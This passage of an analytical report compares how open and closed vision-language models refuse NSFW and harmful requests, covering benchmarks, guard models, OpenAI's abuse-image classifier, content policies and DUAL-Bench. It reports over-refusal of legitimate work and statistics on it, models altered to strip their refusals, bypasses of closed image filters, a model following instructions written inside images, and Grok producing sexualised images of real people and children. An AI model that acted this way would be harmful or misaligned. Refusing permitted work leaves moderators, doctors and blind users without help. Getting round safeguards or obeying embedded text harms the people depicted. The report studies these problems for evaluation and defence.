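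The index so far covers little toxic or NSFW material. Artificial Analysis chose harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons, self-harm and the abuse of children. It has put off non-consensual sexual imagery until a later version, and it left out bias because the correct response is a matter of judgment. A model could therefore do well on the index and still describe legal pornography or explain a racist meme approvingly.

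*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes another tracker, which covers how models behave as autonomous agents. The tracker found large differences between leading models, with open-weight ones doing worst. Agent behavior is even less related to NSFW pictures, since an agent can do damage without anyone asking it for harmful text.

### Results with and without safeguards

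Developers could address this by publishing results both with and without their safeguards, as FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. Testing a model without safeguards shows what it can do, and so how much harm could follow if someone stole the weights or got round the protections. Testing it again with safeguards shows whether it refuses dangerous requests, including when someone attacks it. FAR.AI argues that a weak model can look safe merely because it knows little, so its results don't show whether the same safeguards would be enough for its successor.

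FAR.AI illustrated this with four models from 2024. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it estimated the models' knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to set off refusals. It then turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
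| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Testing only refusals would put o1, Claude and Gemini in one group, although o1 showed far more knowledge of chemistry than Gemini, and a knowledge test on its own would not separate o1 from GPT-4o. FAR.AI stresses that this was a demonstration and that its thresholds for interpreting the figures were arbitrary.

Developers' reports at that time rarely allowed such a comparison. OpenAI had published both kinds of result for o1. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude but had not reported results for the finished models, and Google had reported results only for Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards. Open-weight developers disclosed less. Meta described Llama 3.1's weapons tests in one vague sentence, Alibaba published basic results for Qwen2.5, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation of R1.

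For NSFW pictures, the equivalent of chemistry knowledge is the ability to recognise what they show. Testing recognition as well as refusal would show, for example, whether Oryx1.5-7B's descriptions were harmless only because it didn't recognise what was in the videos.

FAR.AI's "after" results can include both safety tuning and filters, so a before-and-after split is still too coarse for comparing open and closed VLMs. A hosted model is worth testing in three states: before safety tuning, after tuning but without the filter, and with all safeguards on. An open-weight release corresponds to the second state. If OpenAI or Anthropic published refusal rates for NSFW images in that state, anyone could compare them directly with Qwen's or Gemma's. Google tested the open Gemma 4 in that state, and customers can bring Gemini closer to it by switching off the adjustable filter.

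### Guard models for open deployments

Someone who runs a service on an open-weight VLM can add the missing filters with a guard model, a separate classifier that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. Several guard models are open-weight. Meta's Llama Guard 4 checks both text and images. Google's ShieldGemma 2 checks images for sexual, violent and dangerous content. LlavaGuard, developed by academic researchers, checks images against a written policy.

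OpenAI released two guard models for text in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Each time they run, they receive a written policy along with the message or conversation to classify, reason about how the policy applies, and return a verdict. A conventional classifier learns its rules from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the rules requires new examples and more training. With the gpt-oss-safeguard models, a medical forum could permit clinical nudity and forbid pornography, and later change those rules just by editing the policy. OpenAI says the approach suits new or subtle kinds of harm and cases where a well-explained verdict matters more than speed.

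A text guard can't examine images, so it would allow the prompt "describe this image" whatever the photograph showed. It could still block the VLM's answer if the description were explicit. Running the guard also adds considerable computation for a small service, since even the 20-billion-parameter version has nearly three times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model it might guard.

A guard that takes images would have to recognise NSFW content reliably. The older moderation tests suggest that open-weight models would do this better for pornography than for hateful memes. The filters on closed endpoints may have the same weakness, as GPT-4V also did worst on hate in *UnsafeBench*. These results come from general-purpose VLMs, though, and a dedicated guard may do better.

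Even a perfect guard protects only where someone chooses to use it. A company that offers Qwen3-VL to schoolchildren has good reason to add one, but a person who wants the model to write abuse can run the same weights without it.

### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

Hash matching can't find child abuse images that nobody has reported before, so operators need another method for those. Platforms have relied on very few classifiers to detect new images, and the makers of those classifiers disclosed little about how well they worked, according to *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026).

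On 16 November 2026, OpenAI introduced another classifier in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* and published a model card with an evaluation. The classifier examines what a picture shows and gives it a risk score, so that human reviewers can start with the most urgent cases. Business Standard reports that it is the first widely available classifier of this kind to also estimate whether a picture is AI-generated. OpenAI worked with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives reports of child sexual abuse material. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that this partnership let OpenAI train and test the classifier on restricted data from past cases.

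In a test on images from real use, human reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's alerts as previously unknown abuse material, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* (2026). OpenAI estimates that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones.

News reports disagree about the second figure. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* says the classifier *falsely* flags 48% fewer images, which would be a smaller improvement than flagging 48% fewer images overall. OpenAI also claims that a flagged image is now about twice as likely to show abuse, which helps decide between the two versions. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images and the new one flags 520, of which 72%, or about 374, are abusive. If the old tool found the same 374,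 the share of flagged images that are abusive rises from 37% to 72%, nearly double. On UA.News' version, the share would rise only from 57% to 72%. The 48% must therefore refer to all flagged images, and false alarms would have fallen by about 77%, if both figures apply to similar sets of images.

These figures cover only the alerts, not the abusive images the classifier misses. The model card reports detection rates by estimated age, race and sex. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the classifier's main signal detected 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed about 39% of the images in the first group and 10% to 16% in the others, so abuse of Black children is more than twice as likely to go undetected if the test set resembles real material. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for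 disclosing the disparity and expect other classifiers to have similar ones, but their makers don't publish comparable figures.

OpenAI offers the classifier for free, but only through its own servers and to organisations it has approved. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that applicants need a way to review flagged pictures and report them to NCMEC. ROOST develops free safety software, including Coop, which provides both. UA.News reports that individual developers without training in reviewing such material can't get access.

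A company that hosts an open-weight VLM may therefore qualify, but someone running the model at home will not. The classifier would also do little to change refusal rates on the NSFW benchmarks, because it is meant to detect child abuse and these benchmarks mostly contain legal pornography, violence and hate speech.

### Models that people change after download

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards as well as decline to add new ones. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, found that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, listed over 6,000 models whose refusals had been removed by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. The process used to require expertise but has become much easier.

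The count shows rapid growth in supply but is weaker evidence of use. It covers only models altered by one method, though the site has fewer models altered in other ways. The same original model may appear many times in different sizes and versions. NPR doesn't report how many of the 6,000 accept images as input, or how many people have downloaded them. The original developers can't see what users ask, because the altered models run on users' own machines.

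The evidence about what people do with altered models is anecdotal. Several X users said they had used them to generate pornography, and someone in a chat room that supported the Islamic State group claimed to have used one to research explosives. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at an American research consortium on terrorism, worries less about the information these models provide than about the encouragement. Some respond enthusiastically to plans for violence, which could push an isolated person further.

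Altered models don't explain the gap in the benchmarks, because Wang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and the others tested open-weight models as their developers had released them. Most of the open models in *MultiTrust-X*, for example, described every NSFW picture even though nobody had modified them to remove their refusals.

Better safety tuning in open-weight models protects against careless and accidental misuse more than against deliberate misuse, because users can download altered copies. Suppose Alibaba trained a VLM to refuse 95% of requests to describe pornography. Ordinary users would meet those refusals, and so would customers of any service that hosted the original weights. A determined user could download an altered copy that refused almost nothing. With a closed model, the same user would still have to get past the training and the filter on every request, and might lose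 their account for trying.

Developers can filter specialised knowledge out of pretraining data, which can make that knowledge hard to restore, but filtering offers less protection against a model's willingness to describe pornography. Sites such as Hugging Face can restrict models made for harmful purposes, according to NPR, which cites the *International AI Safety Report*. However, they can't recall copies already downloaded, and the report also warns that it can be difficult to tell legitimate uses from malicious ones once weights are public.

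### The case for releasing weights anyway

Some people need a model that doesn't refuse. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails help with catching criminals and cybersecurity research. Hunter said the police could use them to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Content moderators also need such models, since one that refuses to classify pornography is useless to them.

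Privacy is another reason to want the weights. An open-weight model can run without an internet connection, so a hospital or a child protection agency can examine sensitive pictures without sending them to a technology company.

The developer of one program for removing safeguards compares AI models to search engines and objects that "this very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. He told NPR that existing power structures will become permanent if only the powerful have unrestricted models. His objection to a few entities setting the rules is strongest where reasonable people disagree, for instance about nudity in art or jokes about religion. It is much weaker for child abuse material, which is illegal to possess in most countries, and he doesn't explain how one could release an unrestricted model for art and jokes without also supplying it for making abuse material.

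OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss-safeguard openly is narrower but also concerns who sets the rules. The licence lets anyone use, change and deploy the two models, and each developer decides which policy to apply and what to do with the classifications. A video game forum and a shop's review page can then set different rules. This argument covers models that only classify content, so it doesn't settle whether a company should release a general-purpose VLM that will write whatever its users want.

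Open weights have also made much of the research on refusals possible. Zong and colleagues needed LLaVA's weights to repair it, and Lee and colleagues needed Llama 2's to trace how vision training changed it. Researchers could do some of this work under private agreements with closed developers, but the developers would then choose who did it and what they could examine.

The harm that these benefits must outweigh varies with the request. An open VLM that describes a pornographic photograph tells the user about an image they already have. One that writes racist abuse for thousands of fake accounts, or encourages someone planning an attack, can hurt people who never chose to use it. A single refusal rate for "unsafe" prompts does not distinguish between these cases.

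## Content policy, over-refusal and exceptions to the pattern

A refusal rate also depends on what the developer has decided to allow, so a low rate may come from a permissive policy instead of weak safety tuning.

A developer may also have different rules for making explicit material and for describing it. Google bans sexually explicit content, according to Legal Service India, but its Gemini models refused only about 5% of the NSFW videos in Wang and colleagues' test. The ban may not cover descriptions, so the low refusal rate isn't necessarily a failure to enforce it.

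### What the developers' rules allow

OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists three tiers of content.

| Tier | What it covers | Transforming material the user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | Not allowed |
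| Restricted | Includes hazardous information and sensitive personal data | Allowed |
| Sensitive | Includes erotica and gore, which the model may produce in appropriate contexts | Allowed |

Transforming material means translating, summarising or otherwise reworking it. Describing an explicit photograph uploaded by the user seems to qualify, so these rules appear to let a model describe legal pornography. Under separate rules, the model should avoid abuse and hateful content directed at protected groups.

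Some users found ChatGPT stricter than the rules. Futurism's *Delayed Climax* reports that one complained on OpenAI's forum that it still refused to write explicit scenes. This is only an anecdote about written erotica, but OpenAI concedes in the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025) that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. A GPT model's refusal rate may therefore overstate how strict OpenAI wants to be.

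The same document lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among the company's goals. This gives the operator of a hosted service a reason to refuse even when a description would hurt nobody. An embarrassing answer in ChatGPT appears under OpenAI's name, whereas Alibaba may never see an answer from a private copy of Qwen. Open-weight developers care about their reputations too, but they probably get less blame for each answer.

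Anthropic's usage policy in 2025 barred sexually explicit material, including erotic chat, which fits the Claude models' high refusal rates for NSFW videos. But the policy governed what customers could generate, so it didn't settle whether Claude should describe a pornographic video for a moderator.

Open-weight developers set rules through licences and use policies. Google's terms for Gemma 3 prohibited using it to generate pornography, with exceptions for scientific, educational, documentary and artistic work. Meta's use policy for Llama 4 banned sexual solicitation and the exploitation of children. Mistral's Pixtral 12B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B were released under Apache 2.0, a general software licence that doesn't restrict what people generate.

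These terms bind the person who downloads the model but don't change its weights. A developer can therefore release a model that refuses nothing under a strict licence, or one trained to refuse a great deal under Apache 2.0. The terms are also hard to enforce on private copies.

### OpenAI's plan for verified adults

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would let verified adults create erotica. When people objected, he replied that the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

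OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in the first quarter of 2026 but delayed it twice. A spokesperson attributed one delay to work that mattered to more users and said the company still believed in "treating adults like adults", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. On 25 March 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

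OpenAI confirmed the hold and again attributed it to its focus on other products, Thubron writes in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*. But employees and investors also worried about the social effects of sexual AI content, and the company's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed the mode, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

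Another problem was that OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so if that error rate applied to all of them, the system would have treated around 12 million minors as adults.

Later testing gives little reason to think that OpenAI has solved this. Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group for children, sent ChatGPT 982 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. The testers mentioned homework and puberty, and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their ages in its replies but never switched the accounts to the version for teenagers, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*. The system also uses signals such as account age and patterns of use, so it might do better with a real teenager's account, but it is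 still hard to excuse missing a user who says they are 13.

The plan still had no launch date on 6 September 2026, and ChatGPT's restrictions on erotic content still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

If the mode had launched, a single refusal rate for ChatGPT would have been much less informative, because the same weights could have produced an erotic story for a verified adult and a refusal for everyone else. Researchers would have needed to test both kinds of account and report which kind each result came from.

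### Grok and other image generators

Grok, xAI's closed model, is the main exception among commercial chatbots. Most others don't usually allow users to generate NSFW images, according to *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* (December 2025), but Grok had a "Spicy" mode and looser restrictions. These systems make or edit images, so their results shouldn't be tabulated with those of VLMs that answer in text, but they show what a closed developer can choose to permit.

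In January 2026, users of the social network X used Grok to undress real people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that showed children, according to *OpenAI and Google take steps to avoid abusive AI imagery*.

xAI's use policy already forbade pornographic depictions of real people. The written rule made little difference while the system still carried out the requests, which is a good reason not to infer a model's behaviour from its developer's policy.

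On 14 January, X's safety team restricted the image editing feature to paying users. By then xAI faced threats of legal action. Thubron reports that the controversy led to bans on Grok in some regions and forced xAI to make changes. The EU and the UK later drew up plans to ban "nudify" apps, which undress people in photographs, by the end of 2026.

The episode shows that keeping weights closed doesn't by itself make a system refuse, though it does let the developer change the system for every user. X could withdraw the feature from its free users at once, which a developer can't do with an image editor that people have already downloaded.

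Other closed image systems had weaknesses. OpenAI fixed a flaw that let people create intimate images with ChatGPT, after a security company reported it. The security company White Circle later found that newer image models from OpenAI and Google let explicit images through more often than their predecessors, according to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*.

Open image editors still generally seem easier to misuse. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tested nine popular ones hosted on Hugging Face, and seven readily edited photographs to undress women. Gemini and ChatGPT block such requests, according to AInauten's *Hugging Face is being used to easily undress women and children*. However, White Circle's findings suggest that determined users can sometimes get around those blocks. Because the nine editors ran on Hugging Face's public website, the results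 reflect its decisions as well as the model developers'.

### Who loses when a model refuses

Undressing a stranger has an obvious victim. Describing an existing picture is different, and some people need a frank description to do their jobs:

- Moderators get no verdict from a refusal and then have to look at the picture themselves.
- A doctor may want help documenting an injury or a rash on a patient's genitals. Ren, Nakov and Naseem, who built a benchmark of over-refusal, argue that models should answer sensitive but legitimate expert questions in medicine.
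- Researchers who study pornography or extremist propaganda may have thousands of pictures to classify, and they can't interpret the results if the model refuses an unknown share of them.

Blind people also use VLMs to find out what is in a picture someone has sent them. If the model refuses, they learn only that something triggered the refusal.

For child abuse images, a specialised tool such as OpenAI's abuse-image classifier suits moderators better than a general model that will describe anything. A flat refusal can also do harm when a user is trying to report abuse. Business Standard reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly commissioned guidance on how AI systems should respond when someone discloses child sexual exploitation.

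Ordinary businesses also run into over-refusal. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, someone building a virtual fitting room complained that Google's image model handled office wear but often refused sleepwear and beachwear. Another user wondered whether the Grok scandal had made Google more cautious, but nobody in the thread could know that. The thread also doesn't show how common these refusals were, because a forum attracts people with problems.

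Whether refusing does more harm than good depends heavily on who is asking. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests to describe sensitive pictures, 980 of them legitimate, and its model refuses 70% of requests regardless of purpose. It refuses 686 legitimate requests to stop 14 others. If those 14 users only wanted a description of a picture they already had, the refusals may not have prevented much harm. Refusing would be much easier to justify for a tool that undresses people in pictures, because each success can injure someone.

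### How DUAL-Bench scores safe completion

*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) measured how 18 VLMs handle a harmless request about a harmful picture. Every prompt was "Describe the image." The pictures showed written requests rather than photographs, for example requests for help with a crime, sexual material or hate speech. The benchmark has 1,200 harmful requests, 100 for each of 12 hazard categories, and a harmless counterpart for each.

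The best response, in Ren and colleagues' view, is a safe completion, which describes the picture and also warns about the harmful request in it. The safe completion rate is

$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{\text{harmful pictures that the model describes with a warning}}{\text{harmful pictures shown}}.$$

Language models judged the responses under two schemes. One sorted them into direct answers and refusals, and the other decided whether each was a safe completion. The schemes overlap because the refusal category includes indirect refusals, so it counts many safe completions as refusals. The overlap is clearest in the human baseline, which has a 100% safe completion rate and a 100% refusal rate, even though the people described every picture with a warning and did not refuse.

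Ren and colleagues calculate over-refusal by subtracting the safe completion rate from the refusal rate. GPT-5-Nano, a small model from OpenAI, had a refusal rate of 14.5% and a safe completion rate of 12.9%, so it refused without helping only 1.6% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for 12 of the models.

| Model | Weights | Counted as refusals | Safe completions | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
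| GPT-5 | Closed | 2.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5-Nano | Closed | 14.5% | 12.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 70.4% | 0.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 13.9% | 3.2% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 8.8% | 0.3% | 8.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | Closed | 6.7% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Open | 7.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Open | 20.9% | 2.8% | 18.1% |
| Pixtral 12B | Open | 2.8% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
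| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 41.2% | 0.2% | 41.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 70.3% | 0.7% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | Open | 7.0% | 0.4% | 6.6% |

In DUAL-Bench, open-weight models don't refuse less often than closed ones. The nine closed models have an average over-refusal rate of 18%, and the nine open-weight models average 21%. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout refused about equally often, while GPT-5 and Pixtral 12B hardly refused at all. This doesn't contradict the results for pornography, since DUAL-Bench contains no explicit photographs. Ren and colleagues used written text so that a model's failure to recognise a picture wouldn't affect the results. The open-weight models' better record with harmful requests in writing probably helped them here too.

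Both groups scored low on safe completion, with the three GPT-5 models averaging 7.9% and the four Qwen models 3.9%. OpenAI's lead comes mostly from the two smaller GPT-5 models. The full-size GPT-5 scored 2.2%, lower than Pixtral 12B (2.7%) and all four Qwen models.

A low score on this measure isn't necessarily alarming. Ren and colleagues worry that direct answers could leak or facilitate harmful content, but they also explain that the pictures contain requests without detailed instructions. A model that accurately reports "the image contains a question about fraud" gives the user no dangerous information, but it fails because it adds no warning. A direct answer would be much worse if the model carried out the written request. The published rates don't separate these two kinds of answer, so they show that models rarely warn users, but not how often the missing warning mattered.

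Most models refused under 2% of the harmless pictures, but Llama 4 Scout refused almost 13%. Ren and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model sometimes treating text in a picture as an instruction when it was supposed to describe the picture. So safety tuning alone doesn't explain why a model fails to do what someone asked.

Small changes to a picture could also alter the result. Ren and colleagues made five variants of each picture by changing its background, angle, font size or language. Putting the text on a noisy background raised GPT-4.1's refusal rate from 70% to 82%. When the text was in Chinese, the share of direct answers fell from 80% to 61% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and from 86% to 62% for GPT-5-Nano. The models that refused most tended to be the least stable, so a moderator using one of them might get a full description of a screenshot but a refusal for a rotated copy.

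### Comparing models from the same developer

If closed models refuse more often because their companies treat hosted services more strictly, a company's hosted models should refuse more often than its open-weight models.

Alibaba's models don't show this pattern in DUAL-Bench. The hosted Qwen-VL-Plus had a refusal rate of 6.7%, compared with 7.6% for the largest downloadable Qwen2.5-VL model and 20.1% and 20.9% for the two smaller ones. The difference between the hosted model and the largest downloadable one could be due to chance, but the smaller ones clearly refused more. Safe completion rates were about the same, at 4.2% for the hosted model and an average of 3.8% for the downloadable ones.

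So hosting a model doesn't automatically make it refuse more, at least at Alibaba and for this kind of request. The comparison can't isolate the effect of hosting, because Qwen-VL-Plus isn't just a downloadable model with an added filter, and its size and training may also differ. Alibaba could also apply stricter rules to explicit photographs than to written requests in pictures.

Among the downloadable models, the smallest refused nearly three times as often as the largest. Wang and colleagues found the same order for NSFW videos. The smallest and largest models come from the same developer and generation, so a general difference between open and closed companies can't explain the gap between them.

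Meta's open-weight models vary even more. Llama 3.2 11B Vision refused 7% of prompts, the larger Llama 3.2 model 36%, Llama 4 Maverick 41% and Llama 4 Scout 70%. Meta evidently could train an open-weight model to refuse as often as GPT-4.1, just as Microsoft had trained Phi-3-Vision to refuse nearly all pornographic pictures.

OpenAI moved in the other direction within a few months, from a refusal rate of 70% for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 to 3% for GPT-5 in August. Both models were closed and ran on OpenAI's servers. By then, OpenAI researchers had proposed training models to give safe completions instead of flat refusals, which may explain the drop. The Appen study found a similar drop in flat refusals between GPT-4o and GPT-5. On DUAL-Bench, however, safe completions rose by only two percentage points, so direct answers replaced nearly all of the lost refusals.

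The most useful comparison for Google's models would test Gemini and Gemma on the same explicit pictures, with Gemini's adjustable filter on and then off. DUAL-Bench includes three Gemini models but no Gemma. Gemma 4's low rate of policy violations can't substitute for a refusal rate, because if the policy permits plain descriptions of nude photographs, Gemma could describe them without violating it.
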